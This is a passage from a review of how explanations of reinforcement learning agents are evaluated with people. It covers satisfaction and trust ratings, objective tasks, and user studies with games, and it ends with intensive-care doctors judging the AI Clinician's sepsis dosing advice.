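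Satisfaction matters because people will probably stop reading explanations they find tedious. But Hoffman and colleagues define it as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system well enough, and they warn that a satisfied user's understanding may be patchy or wrong. An explanation such as "The robot likes to be careful" could therefore score well on satisfaction.

Trust ratings are harder to interpret. One statement on the scale is that the user can count on the tool to be correct all the time. A supervisor who understands the delivery robot should disagree, because the robot does not account for non-slip mats or building work. So a good explanation may well lower the trust score. Hoffman and colleagues want users to trust a system when it deserves trust and mistrust it otherwise. They suggest measuring trust repeatedly because it changes with experience. But researchers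 cannot tell from these ratings whether the trust is deserved unless they also know how often the robot is right.

### What people can do

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) collects tasks that test whether an explanation affects what people can do. The first four tasks in this table suit people checking an agent, and the next two suit its teammates. Researchers can measure time in either case.

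| Task | With the delivery robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Which route will it take when it is empty? | People can guess, and one action reveals little about a long plan |
| Identify the goal | Did its designers reward speed, safety or quiet stairwells? | Researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal |
| Identify the sub-goal | Is it heading for the lift, the parcel shelf or the charger? | There is no agreed way to establish an agent's true sub-goal |
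| Find a change that alters the action | What would make it take the short route? | Finding the smallest such change can take a lot of computation |
| Complete a task with the agent | How many points do the robot and its supervisor earn in a morning? | A team may do well without any explanation |
| Reduce conflict between teammates | How often do the robot and a colleague block each other in a doorway? | Conflict is difficult to measure |
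| Answer quickly | How long does the supervisor take to decide? | Times vary a lot, and a quick answer may be wrong |

Someone who always predicts that the delivery robot will take the short route will be right in three of the four situations, scoring 75% without understanding the robot at all. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing situations in which the rules people might have in mind predict different routes. Asking about a loaded robot on a floor without stairs tests whether users confuse the robot with the overcautious one, and asking about an empty robot on the same floor tests whether they confuse it with the matching robot.

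To test an explanation, one has to ask about a different situation or ask a question that the explanation doesn't already answer. After reading "it took the long way because it had a load", anyone can say which route the robot took. Similarly, anyone who reads "without the load, it would have used the stairs" can name a change that would have altered the robot's action.

Sometimes the explanation gives the answer away less obviously. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pacman agents to pursue four goals and asked 100 people to identify the goals from explanations. Only one goal, losing a life as fast as possible, had negative rewards, so people who saw the agent's expected rewards could recognise it from the minus signs alone.

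Testing an explanation by having a person and a robot complete a task together has a different problem, because the explanation can improve the result only when the robot is wrong. The delivery robot's policy is the best possible one for its four situations. If these are equally common, a supervisor who approves every route without reading any explanations earns 5.125 points per trip on average, and no explanation could raise that. An explanation could help if, for example, non-slip mats had made the detour unnecessary.

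Towers and colleagues found no significant difference in response time between right and wrong answers for three of their four kinds of explanation. For the fourth, which only described the agent's next action, right answers took longer. They suggest that people needed the extra time to imagine how the action might serve each goal, so a quick answer doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is good.

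These tasks do not directly test whether users can tell when an agent will fail. One way to do so is to plant a fault and ask people to find it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, describe an earlier study of this kind, in which a Space Invaders agent could not see the position of its own ship. They propose to go further and measure whether an explanation helps to repair the fault. A language model would receive a broken agent and an explanation method, try to mend the agent, and earn a score:

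score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken)

P is the agent's average performance. Suppose a fault makes the delivery robot always take the short route, which lowers its average from 5.125 points to 4.625. A repair that restores the detour on three-quarters of the trips that need it raises the average to 5 and scores 0.75. To isolate the benefit of the explanation, Rachum and colleagues would subtract the score that the same language model achieves without it. They expect some explanation methods to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

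Rachum and colleagues published this plan in August 2026, before running the test. It is meant for developers, since end users cannot repair a policy. They regard the language model as a way to filter methods, not as a substitute for people.

### Can people be trusted to judge explanations?

Xiong and colleagues chose automatic scores because they fear that relying too much on human evaluation rewards explanations for being persuasive, since people favour simple ones. They add that human studies are expensive and that the results depend on the participants' skill. Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers have to test explanations on people because explanations are for people. But they don't think users' ratings are enough, because ratings measure opinions rather than whether an explanation helps with a particular problem.

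Xiong and colleagues are right to worry about ratings. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an experiment in which people chose when to claim a US state pension. They were as satisfied with empty explanations as with informative ones, although the informative ones led to better decisions.

Their objection is weaker when the task has a right answer. If users have to predict the robot's route on an unfamiliar floor, its actual route shows whether they are right. A persuasive but false explanation will then lead them to the wrong answer, but only if the test includes situations where that explanation predicts a different route from the one the robot takes. The false rule "go the long way when loaded" would pass any test held in a building where every short route passes stairs. A program that compares the rule with the policy in thousands of simulated situations could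 find the error with far less effort than a study would take.

Gyevnar and Towers are right that a faithfulness score cannot show whether an explanation is useful. SARFA had the second-worst AIM score on the pole-balancing task, yet its saliency maps helped club players solve chess puzzles. These results don't conflict, because balancing a pole is very different from playing chess, but nobody could have predicted the chess result from the AIM score.

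Even in *XRL-Bench*, one case of engineers using TabularSHAP is better evidence of its usefulness than any of the five evaluation scores, although it was not a controlled experiment. The engineers, at the games company NetEase, wanted to know why a computer-controlled fighter repeated an attack when an expert would have gone on to a special move. TabularSHAP showed that the main reason was an input that marked the special move as unavailable. They then found a bug that kept the game from registering the fighter as standing on the ground after the attack.

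Both kinds of test are therefore worth running. If users predict the robot's actions badly, the explanation may have been false or merely hard to understand, and a faithfulness test can help determine which.

Most researchers do not test their explanations on people. Saulières found user studies in 55 of 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, or 23%. An earlier count by Milani and colleagues, cited by Towers and colleagues, was 16 of 74, or 22%. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found only 128 such papers among 18,254 on explainable AI in general, or 0.7%. Their figure is probably too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" but not for "user study". But they point out that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be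 only 7%.

Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Some asked little more than whether people thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

### What does a sound study contain?

Researchers should first state who needs the explanation and what it should help them do, because this determines the test task. To test an explanation for the robot's supervisor, they should ask people when to overrule the robot. To test one for a colleague, they should ask which door the robot will use. Neither task would test whether the person at the foot of the stairs has learned enough to argue about the penalty for a fall.

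Recent studies do not always connect their tests to something a user would do. Qian and colleagues gave people a readable version of a game-playing policy and asked them to use it to predict the agent's next action. They also showed people clips of agents following the original and readable policies, and asked how much they trusted each agent's decisions. The prediction task tests whether people can follow the rules while looking at them. The ratings show which agent people trust more, but not whether it deserves that trust. It isn't clear what a user would do with the ability to follow the rules or to rate the agents.

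A study also needs a group that receives no explanation, because people may do well by guessing or from what they already know. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that this group could instead receive a plain description of the agent's next action. Rachum and colleagues mention ALMANACS, a benchmark for explanations of language models, on which no explanation method did better than giving no explanation.

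Shymanski and colleagues recommend a further control group that receives empty explanations, in case any text affects how people behave. They tested this with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). The empty explanations said things like "This move is the most advantageous", while the informative ones named the tactic, such as a pawn attacking two pieces at once. During practice, people with empty explanations did significantly better than people with none. Everyone then solved new puzzles without help. People who had received informative explanations did significantly better than those who had received empty ones, but not significantly better than those who had received none. The study needed both control groups to show these differences.

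The test should also use new cases, because the benefit of the empty explanations in the experiment did not last beyond the practice puzzles. Whether to take the explanations away during the test depends on how people will use them. A supervisor who will always have the explanation on a screen can keep it during the test, but a colleague who has to anticipate the robot in a corridor should be tested without it.

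Some of the robot's choices in the test should be wrong. In a study with 20 trips, for example, the supervisor might need to accept the robot's route 16 times and overrule it 4 times. An explanation that merely inspires trust would lead people to accept all 20 routes and score 80%, while a useful one would help them spot the four mistakes. If the robot were right on every trip, both explanations would score 100%. Researchers should also report separately how often people accept good routes and how often they reject bad ones, since a single score can hide blind trust. Hoffman and colleagues similarly argue that people learn when to rely on a system by encountering hard cases near the limits of what it can do.

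The participants should resemble the people who will use the explanation. Suh and colleagues found that many studies tested college students even when the intended users were pilots, doctors or security experts. Others recruited only two or three experts. For the delivery robot, a study of porters would reveal little about how well an explanation works for visitors, because porters already know how carrying a load affects the use of stairs.

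Participants should also say how confident they are in each answer. Suppose two supervisors each judge 14 of 20 trips correctly. One who is unsure about the other six can check before acting, while one who is sure about all 20 will make six mistakes. Towers and colleagues found that their participants were often overconfident. Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking people to justify their predictions, because good performance does not guarantee good understanding. They cite research in which people could control a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or even wrong.

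Finally, each participant has to answer enough questions, and answer them carefully. Boggess and colleagues included a demonstration, attention checks and bonus payments in their study of robot teams. Towers and colleagues checked that people understood the instructions, but say they would add attention checks if they repeated the survey. They asked only four questions about each kind of explanation, with four possible answers to each, so a person who guessed every time had a 26% chance of getting at least half right. They are considering ten or twelve questions for a future survey, and with twelve that chance would fall to about 5%.

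## Which explanations do best when lay users are tested?

Several researchers have tested how different kinds of explanation compare for people without training in AI, usually with a simple computer game. Their results don't yield a single ranking, largely because the tasks differed between studies.

### Identifying an agent's goal

In the Ms. Pacman study by Towers and colleagues, 100 people had to work out which of these four goals an agent was pursuing:

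- Eat dots: 1 point per dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: 1 point for each. An energy pill makes the ghosts edible for a short time.
- Survive: half a point for every step alive.
- Lose a life: minus half a point for every step alive.

Each question showed one moment of a game and an explanation of the agent's decision. Participants chose a goal and said how confident they were. They answered four questions with each kind of explanation, and someone who guessed would be right 25% of the time. In this table, confident answers are those that people rated "confident" or "very confident":

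| Explanation | Correct | Share of answers that were confident | Correct among confident answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Statement of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

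Only the videos, which came from the agent's training, helped people do clearly better than guessing for every goal. With them, 44 people got at least three of the four questions right, compared with five to nine for each of the other explanations. Accuracy with the videos still ranged from 69% for the agent that ate pills and ghosts to 41% for the one that ate dots. People often thought the latter was hunting ghosts, probably because an agent in a maze full of dots eats them whatever its goal is.

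The reward forecasts helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to die. People identified that goal half the time, because it was the only one with negative rewards, but they were right about 30% of the time for the other three goals. Stating the agent's next action seemed to help people identify the agent whose goal was to survive, with 46.5% of answers correct. However, people who saw these statements chose "survive" for 36% of all their answers, so they would often have been right about that agent just because they favored that answer. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent wants to live or eat.

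The saliency maps did no better than guessing, but the mistakes were not random. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong:

| Actual goal | Most common answer with a saliency map |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | Survive |
| Survive | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
| Lose a life | Eat dots |

Towers and colleagues explain that such a map misleads people when they and the network rely on different features for the same goal. Even a perfectly faithful map could mislead people, because an agent that flees from ghosts and one that runs into them both need to know where the ghosts are.

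People were confident about nearly half of their answers with saliency maps, but only 24% of those answers were right. Self-rated understanding was no better a guide to accuracy. People rated their understanding almost as high with the statement of the next action as with the videos, although their accuracy was 24 percentage points lower. The reward forecasts came second in accuracy but got the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, so a developer who relied on ratings would have dropped them and kept the next-action statements.

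The videos may have succeeded more because they showed the agent acting than because they explained its policy. No group saw an ordinary clip of the agent playing on from the moment in question, which might have worked just as well. The 53% score is also modest, and the best participant got nine of all 16 questions right.

### Why did reward bars beat videos elsewhere?

Septon and colleagues found the opposite order. In both their highway and Ms. Pacman studies, people who saw reward bars judged an agent's priorities better than people who watched videos. One of the Ms. Pacman agents preferred normal pills, another power pills and a third ghosts.

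Septon and colleagues' reward explanations labelled each bar with its type of reward, such as "eating normal pills", so participants could find most of the answer by comparing the bars. The forecasts in the goal study gave only the amount and timing of rewards, so participants had to work out, for example, whether one point every few steps was more likely to come from dots or from ghosts.

The videos also differed. Towers and colleagues chose goals that should produce visibly different behaviour, whereas two highway agents that both change lanes and speed up may look very similar even if one values speed more. Labelled rewards are therefore most useful when users can't tell the agent's priorities from its behaviour alone.

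*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) combined reward bars with a display of what would have followed a different action. Each explanation alone helped people identify an agent's preferences better than guessing, and the two together worked significantly better than either. The choice of moments shown also mattered here, since with typical moments neither explanation alone was always better than guessing.

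*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested pictures of slightly altered game screens that would have made the agent act differently. The pictures helped people understand which strategies the agents pursued, but did not help them choose a suitable agent for a particular task, which also requires knowing how well each agent achieves its goals.

### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* used a more open question. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues studied 124 people at Oregon State University in two-hour laboratory sessions, excluding anyone who majored in computer science or had taken an AI course. They built a small strategy game in which the agent must attack something in one of the map's four quarters every turn. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its allies.

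For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack and then saw its choice. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, and one saw both. Participants then described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Four basic ideas, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score, were worth 25% each, with small adjustments for further insights and errors.

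Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with none. Participants who saw reward bars, alone or with saliency maps, did significantly better than those who did not. The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05).

The two formats also seemed to reveal different things:

| What participants noticed | People who mentioned it | Of these, how many had seen the relevant format |
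|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises its score | 46 | 36 had seen reward bars |
| It considers future turns | 13 | 9 had seen reward bars |
| It is too afraid of harming allies | 8 | 8 had seen reward bars |
| It behaves differently when close to death | 15 | 10 had seen saliency maps |

Some of these differences could be luck. Because about half of all participants saw each format, 10 or more out of 15 would happen by chance about 15% of the time, 9 or more out of 13 about 13% of the time, and 8 out of 8 less than 1% of the time.

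The most interesting finding is that eight people without AI training noticed that the agent overestimated its losses from harming allies, because nobody could have seen this fault in its behaviour. The bars showed large expected losses from harming allies, even for attacks on enemies, yet the trained agent apparently never attacked an ally unless it had no other option. During training, the agent sometimes attacked at random and hit its own side. Its Q-values still included the losses from these accidents, although the trained agent no longer made random moves.

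Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, no group was best throughout, and no group improved with practice. The pattern depended on the decision:

- In four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people with no explanation were right, so there was little to explain.
- When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. In one such case, everyone who had only reward bars was wrong. The choice depended on the agent's own health, which the saliency maps could have shown them.
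- When the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting an ally, 77% of participants were wrong. Most of those who were right had seen reward bars.
- In three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. For one of these, a simple rule, that the agent attacks the enemy with the lowest health, gave the right answer. People with more information tried to take all of it into account.

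At every decision, using both explanations also added more time than the sum of what saliency maps and reward bars each added alone. The group given both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) similarly warns that the combination was "far from a panacea". It may suit someone who can study an agent at leisure, but an operator with seconds to decide could be better off with one format or none.

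### Which moments should people see?

Every local explanation is about a particular moment, which someone has to choose. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested how much this choice matters compared with adding saliency maps. They showed 133 people summaries of Ms. Pacman agents, each made of five short clips. The clips showed either random moments or moments where the agent's choice made the most difference, selected by a version of HIGHLIGHTS. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map as a green overlay on the video.

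The three agents were an ordinary one, one that earned points only for power pills, and one with a heavy extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Participants named up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, with points for right answers and deductions for wrong ones. They also chose which of two agents should play for them, in three comparisons:

| Summary | Score for naming objects | Better agent chosen |
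|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing clips of important moments instead of random ones significantly improved participants' naming of objects, with or without maps. It also significantly improved their choice of agent when there were no maps. The maps had no significant effect on any measure, though improvements in the choice of agent with random clips (p = 0.062) and in written descriptions of strategy with important clips (p = 0.088) were close to significant.

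Most participants seem to have ignored the maps, since fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers mentioned the green highlighting. Highlighting spread over many areas meant that the agent had not yet learned which information mattered, but some people in pilot tests thought such an agent was good because it appeared to be considering more information.

The maps did help some people notice that the agents relied mostly on the area around Ms. Pacman, while clips of important moments helped people identify the agents' goals. This matches the difference between explaining an agent's inputs and explaining its purpose. The 17 participants with AI training who completed the agent comparisons did better with maps than without, but each group had only four or five of them, so this is only weak evidence.

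When Septon and colleagues used the same kind of selection on its own, it helped people judge the Ms. Pacman agents but not the highway-driving agents, perhaps because a simple highway allows fewer distinct ways to drive. Adding it to reward bars gave no significant overall improvement.

Showing important moments may help when an agent's preferences are nearly equal, though. The agent that preferred ghosts expected only slightly more reward from them than from normal pills. Among people who saw important moments, about 30% of answers put ghosts first, with or without reward bars. Among those who saw random moments, it was 20% with reward bars and 12% without. Since there were three possible answers, even 30% is no better than guessing.

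### Has an update made the policy better?

Users who can correct an agent must also judge whether the correction worked. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with 280 people and an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. Participants knew the score for each ball and the penalty for lava. They watched the agent, marked the moves they disagreed with and said what it should have done. The program then picked, from a small set of policies trained in advance, the one that best matched their corrections.

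One group was simply told of the update, which took effect automatically. The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. What differed was the grid on which they saw them:

- the grid on which they had given their corrections
- a random grid
- the grid on which the two policies' scores differed most

After five rounds, participants decided whether the agent or they themselves should play for a bonus.

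Updates often made the agent worse. In the group with automatic updates, 35% of updates failed to improve the agent's average score over 18 test grids. People who saw the original grid again judged 42.0% of harmful updates correctly, which is worse than chance. People who saw the grid with the biggest difference judged 72.7% correctly.

A replay of the original situation can mislead people even when it is accurate. Suppose a robot works in a building with stairs on four of its five floors, and it takes the long way whenever it has a load. Its supervisor corrects it on the floor without stairs, and the update makes it take the short route everywhere. A replay on that floor shows a real gain of 3 points per loaded trip. But the robot loses 2 points per loaded trip on each of the other four floors, so it does worse overall.

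Showing the biggest difference can also mislead the supervisor. In this example, that difference is also on the floor without stairs, so the supervisor would see the same replay. The method also requires the user's score for each outcome. In the experiment everyone used the same scores, so the program could have simply told participants which policy was better. Choosing a revealing comparison would be harder if the program had to estimate the user's preferences.

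The comparisons also affected what people did with the agent. People who saw the biggest difference ended with better agents, which scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for those who saw random grids and 8.11 for those who saw no comparison. This was also the only group in which people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than people who played themselves. That is better evidence of well-placed trust than a high rate of delegation, which could also come from blind trust.

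Satisfaction ratings did not reflect these results. They averaged 4.98 for the original grid, 4.90 for the biggest difference and 4.61 for random grids, with no significant differences. People found the original grid significantly more helpful for seeing how their feedback had changed the agent. They were probably right, but seeing that change did not help them decide whether to keep the update.

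### Following an agent's advice

In *ADESSE*, Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues tested explanations on people who made their own decisions with advice from an agent. Their 28 participants played taxi drivers on a grid of 400 squares. The agent predicted where passengers would appear and recommended a move. A driver earned 10 points for delivering a passenger and lost 1 for each step with an empty taxi.

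ADESSE shows a single map coloured by expected demand relative to the number of taxis. An arrow in each square shows the policy's preferred move, and darker arrows mark squares where the choice matters more. Players can also call up a list of the features that contributed most to a demand forecast. The same people also played with five saliency maps produced by LIME, a popular attribution method. They made twelve moves with each kind of explanation. Half the players started with ADESSE and half with LIME.

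With ADESSE, players took 27% less time per move and rated the explanations significantly higher on all seven questions. They also earned more points (98.18 compared with 90.18), but this difference was not significant (p = 0.0796). The paper's abstract still lists it among the benefits.

The comparison does not show what caused the difference. Schleibaum and colleagues recorded how often players followed the advice but did not report the figure in their results. Players with ADESSE may have followed the agent more often, or they may have become better at spotting bad advice. The study also had no group that received advice without an explanation. Five saliency maps are a lot to read before every move, so ADESSE may have done better partly because the alternative was weak.

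### Where the results agree and conflict

| Study | Task | What worked best | Did ratings match performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers and colleagues | Identify the goal | Videos of similar situations | No |
| Septon and colleagues | Judge priorities | Reward bars | No |
| *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* | Name important objects | Clips of important moments | Yes |
| Solomon and colleagues | Judge an update | The most different grid | No |
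| Schleibaum and colleagues | Play with advice | One map with arrows | Yes, for speed |

Saliency maps alone did not produce a significant benefit in any of these studies. They may still help lay people slightly, in a way the studies were too small to detect, because three comparisons in two studies came close to significance, all in the maps' favour. But people in the goal study also misread the maps in a consistent direction, and a larger study would not correct that.

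Explanations of what an agent expects or is trying to achieve did better. This fits how people seem to learn about agents. When people in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* explained a robot's policy in their own words, they mostly referred to goals, costs and trade-offs. However, most of the tasks above also concerned goals or priorities, which gives such explanations an advantage. Of these studies, only the laboratory one asked people to predict individual moves, and its reward bars helped with some decisions but not others. A study that asked people which inputs a policy depends on might favour saliency maps.

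Differences in the time available explain much of the apparent conflict in the evidence on combining explanations. People with both saliency maps and reward bars gave the best descriptions after two hours with the agent, but made some of the worst predictions when they had a few minutes per prediction. Letting users request the second explanation, as the laboratory researchers suggest, could preserve most of the benefit without slowing everyone down.

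Ratings are harder to interpret. They didn't match performance in three of the five studies in the table, and people in *GANterfactual-RL* were dissatisfied with pictures that had helped them. But they did match performance in the taxi game, in the summary study when people named objects, and in the study of robot teams by Boggess and colleagues. One possible reason is that people can tell when an explanation is tedious or scattered, such as five saliency maps or a separate explanation for each robot, but can't easily tell when a clear explanation leaves out what they need. For example, the statement of the next action was clear but almost useless for identifying a goal.

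### What simple games leave untested

Four of these studies used Ms. Pacman, so some of the results may be specific to that game. Its rules take a few minutes to learn, everything relevant is on the screen, and the consequences of a move usually follow within seconds. None of this is true of a policy that recommends drugs or sets credit limits. Labels such as "eating normal pills" are also unusually easy to understand, whereas a reward bar for a change in a patient's immune response would itself need explaining.

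Most participants came from the crowdsourcing sites Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and several studies accepted only people from a few English-speaking countries. They typically spent 15 to 30 minutes on the task, were paid a few pounds or dollars plus a small bonus, and had no reason to care about the agent afterwards. Someone who works beside a robot for a year might learn to read a saliency map that confuses a newcomer, or might stop reading explanations altogether, and a single session can't show either.

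The tasks also leave out people affected by an agent's decisions, who are among those who need explanations most. The update study and the taxi game resemble an operator's job of accepting or rejecting what an agent does. But no participant in any of these studies had to work out whether a decision affecting them was wrong, or what to say to contest it.

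## How much does a user's domain expertise matter?

Domain expertise, or knowledge of the task, can make up for an incomplete explanation. It let the club players find the tactic behind SARFA's saliency maps, and it would let a porter who hears only "stairs and load" guess that the robot is avoiding falls.

Domain expertise can also mislead people, since the porter would guess the same about the matching robot. An expert may also reject good advice because the reason for it is unfamiliar. If the robot had learned to avoid a corridor on days when cleaners polish the floor, a porter who didn't know about the polishing might report a fault.

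### Doctors and the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is a reinforcement learning policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its developers trained it on the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. Doctors disagree about the best doses for sepsis, so researchers usually can't mark a doctor's choice as right or wrong.

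Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 patient cases each, the first four for practice. For each case, the doctors chose doses of both drugs for the next hour. They saw one of the following:

- the patient's data only
- the data and the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients
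- the data and the AI Clinician's recommended doses
- the data, the recommended doses and an explanation that listed five features of the patient

Different doctors saw the same patient with different kinds of help, so the researchers could compare their doses. This table shows how far the doses differed, in either direction, from those of doctors who saw only the data:

| Extra information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
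|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice had a significant effect with or without the explanation, while other doctors' doses did not. The explanation had no additional effect. Doctors who received the explanation spent 83 seconds on each case, the same as doctors who had no help.

The doctors also rated the explanations low for usefulness. On a scale from 1 to 5, senior doctors gave them 1.97 on average and the others gave them 2.22. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. Doctors with a more positive attitude to AI did not follow its advice significantly more closely either, and years of experience made almost no difference.

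These results measure the AI's influence on doctors' doses. The study couldn't show whether doctors who moved closer to the AI's dose treated their patients better or worse.

The explanation also left doctors to work out much of the reasoning themselves. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and has one recommendation for each group. The explanation listed the five features on which the patient was closest to the group's average. A doctor could learn from these why the policy had put the patient in that group, but not why the recommended doses suited the group. In the robot example, this would be like telling the supervisor that the weight sensor had identified a loaded trip, without explaining why loaded trips past the stairs should take the long way.

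### Why do doctors reject unfamiliar reasons?

Several doctors commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox in this. AI is valuable partly because it can find patterns in large datasets that doctors cannot see. But if doctors judge explanations by what they know about the body, an explanation based on such a pattern will probably not persuade them.

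The paradox is real, but it may not have occurred here. The method could have produced odd lists even if the policy had discovered nothing new. For example, a patient with a normal temperature is close to the average of every group in which most temperatures are normal, so temperature could rank among the top five features while doing little to distinguish the patient's group from the others. A doctor who dismissed such a list would be right to reject the explanation but still wouldn't know whether the dose was good.

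*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail on how doctors reason about such advice. The researchers asked 24 intensive-care clinicians, 15 of them senior doctors, to think aloud while treating four patients. The advice came from a copy of the AI Clinician, and the researchers chose patients for whom it differed from the most common treatment. The clinicians treated one patient without AI, and then received plain advice, advice with a chart of influential features, and advice with a ranking of five alternative treatments.

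The clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the feature chart. But their choices matched the AI's combination of treatments about 42% of the time however it was presented, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen it. Everyone saw the presentations in the same order, so some of the rise in ratings may have come from growing familiarity.

One clinician had assumed that a recommendation depended on the pressure in a large vein near the heart, but the chart listed blood urea nitrogen, which mainly indicates how well the kidneys work. Another clinician could not see why low blood urea nitrogen should favour fluids over vasopressors, and went against the AI. This clinician knew the input and looked for the rule for combining inputs into a recommendation, but medical training did not supply one. A lay person would probably not have noticed that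 anything was missing.

Others objected that the advice departed from the guidelines, which recommend fluids first and vasopressors if the blood pressure stays low. Eight of the 24 said they expected the AI to follow the guidelines. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that some evidence favours giving vasopressors early, so it is impossible to know whether the AI's advice or the objection to it was right. An AI that always agreed with the guidelines would be easy to accept but would add little to them.

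More evidence might persuade doctors when an explanation can't. The doctors in the 86-person study considered randomised trials more important than observational evidence when deciding whether to use an AI system. A trial can show that unfamiliar advice works on average, even if nobody can explain why, but a doctor would still have to decide whether the advice suits a particular patient.

### Accepting half of the advice

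Half of the clinicians who thought aloud did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. For example, they accepted the recommended fluids but not the vasopressor, or agreed with both but postponed one. Of the rest, seven ignored the advice completely, three followed it either fully or not at all, and two always accepted at least part of it.

Negotiating is risky with a policy's advice, although it is a sensible way to use a colleague's. The AI Clinician's Q-value for a pair of doses assumes that the patient gets both and that the policy chooses every later dose. A clinician who gives the fluids now and reconsiders the vasopressor in two hours is following a plan whose value nobody has estimated. An explanation for doctors should probably make this clear and show the estimate for each drug on its own.

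The clinicians also knew how to get information that the policy lacked. Eleven of them wanted to examine the patient further, for instance by using ultrasound or by raising the legs to see whether more fluid would help. Like the supervisor who knows about the non-slip mats, an expert can add information as well as judge the policy's reasons, but needs to know which inputs the policy already has. A list of the five most influential features doesn't show whether a piece of information is missing or is among the other forty or so.

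### Can experts spot unsafe advice?

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), a later study by the same group, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients and received AI advice for each. The researchers had invented the advice, and for two of the six patients it was dangerous. One unsafe recommendation was to increase the vasopressor dramatically for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The doctors then said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the advice.

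The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The paper's abstract gives 92% because it also counts cases where doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the advice. Without that second opinion, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, or about 44 of 152. The unsafe doses were extreme, so doctors would probably miss more of the subtler mistakes a real policy might make.

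Senior doctors were not significantly better than junior ones at stopping unsafe advice. The two groups differed more clearly in how often they wanted a second opinion, which was in 70% of cases for juniors and 28% for seniors. After some of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse argued from a script that the doctor should let the AI proceed, and two doctors, both junior, gave in.

The AI screen also showed four explanations: how much better the recommended doses were than the alternatives according to the Q-values, the predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most important features, and the three past cases that had most influenced training. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 of the doctors looked. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average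 of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the additional looks were at the advice itself. Each explanation drew 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small to be significant with so few doctors.

For each patient, the four explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so doctors couldn't use them to tell the difference. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and explanations might still help doctors catch mistakes. The experiment does show that doctors can reject most doses that are grossly unsafe using their own knowledge. Lay users can't do this, so they depend on someone else to check the advice.

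The same knowledge led the doctors to stop more than a quarter of the safe advice. Festor and colleagues call this a "mysterious oracle dilemma". A policy meant to improve on current practice must sometimes depart from it. The doctor must then tell a better idea from a mistake, and familiarity with current practice is little help because both are unfamiliar.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

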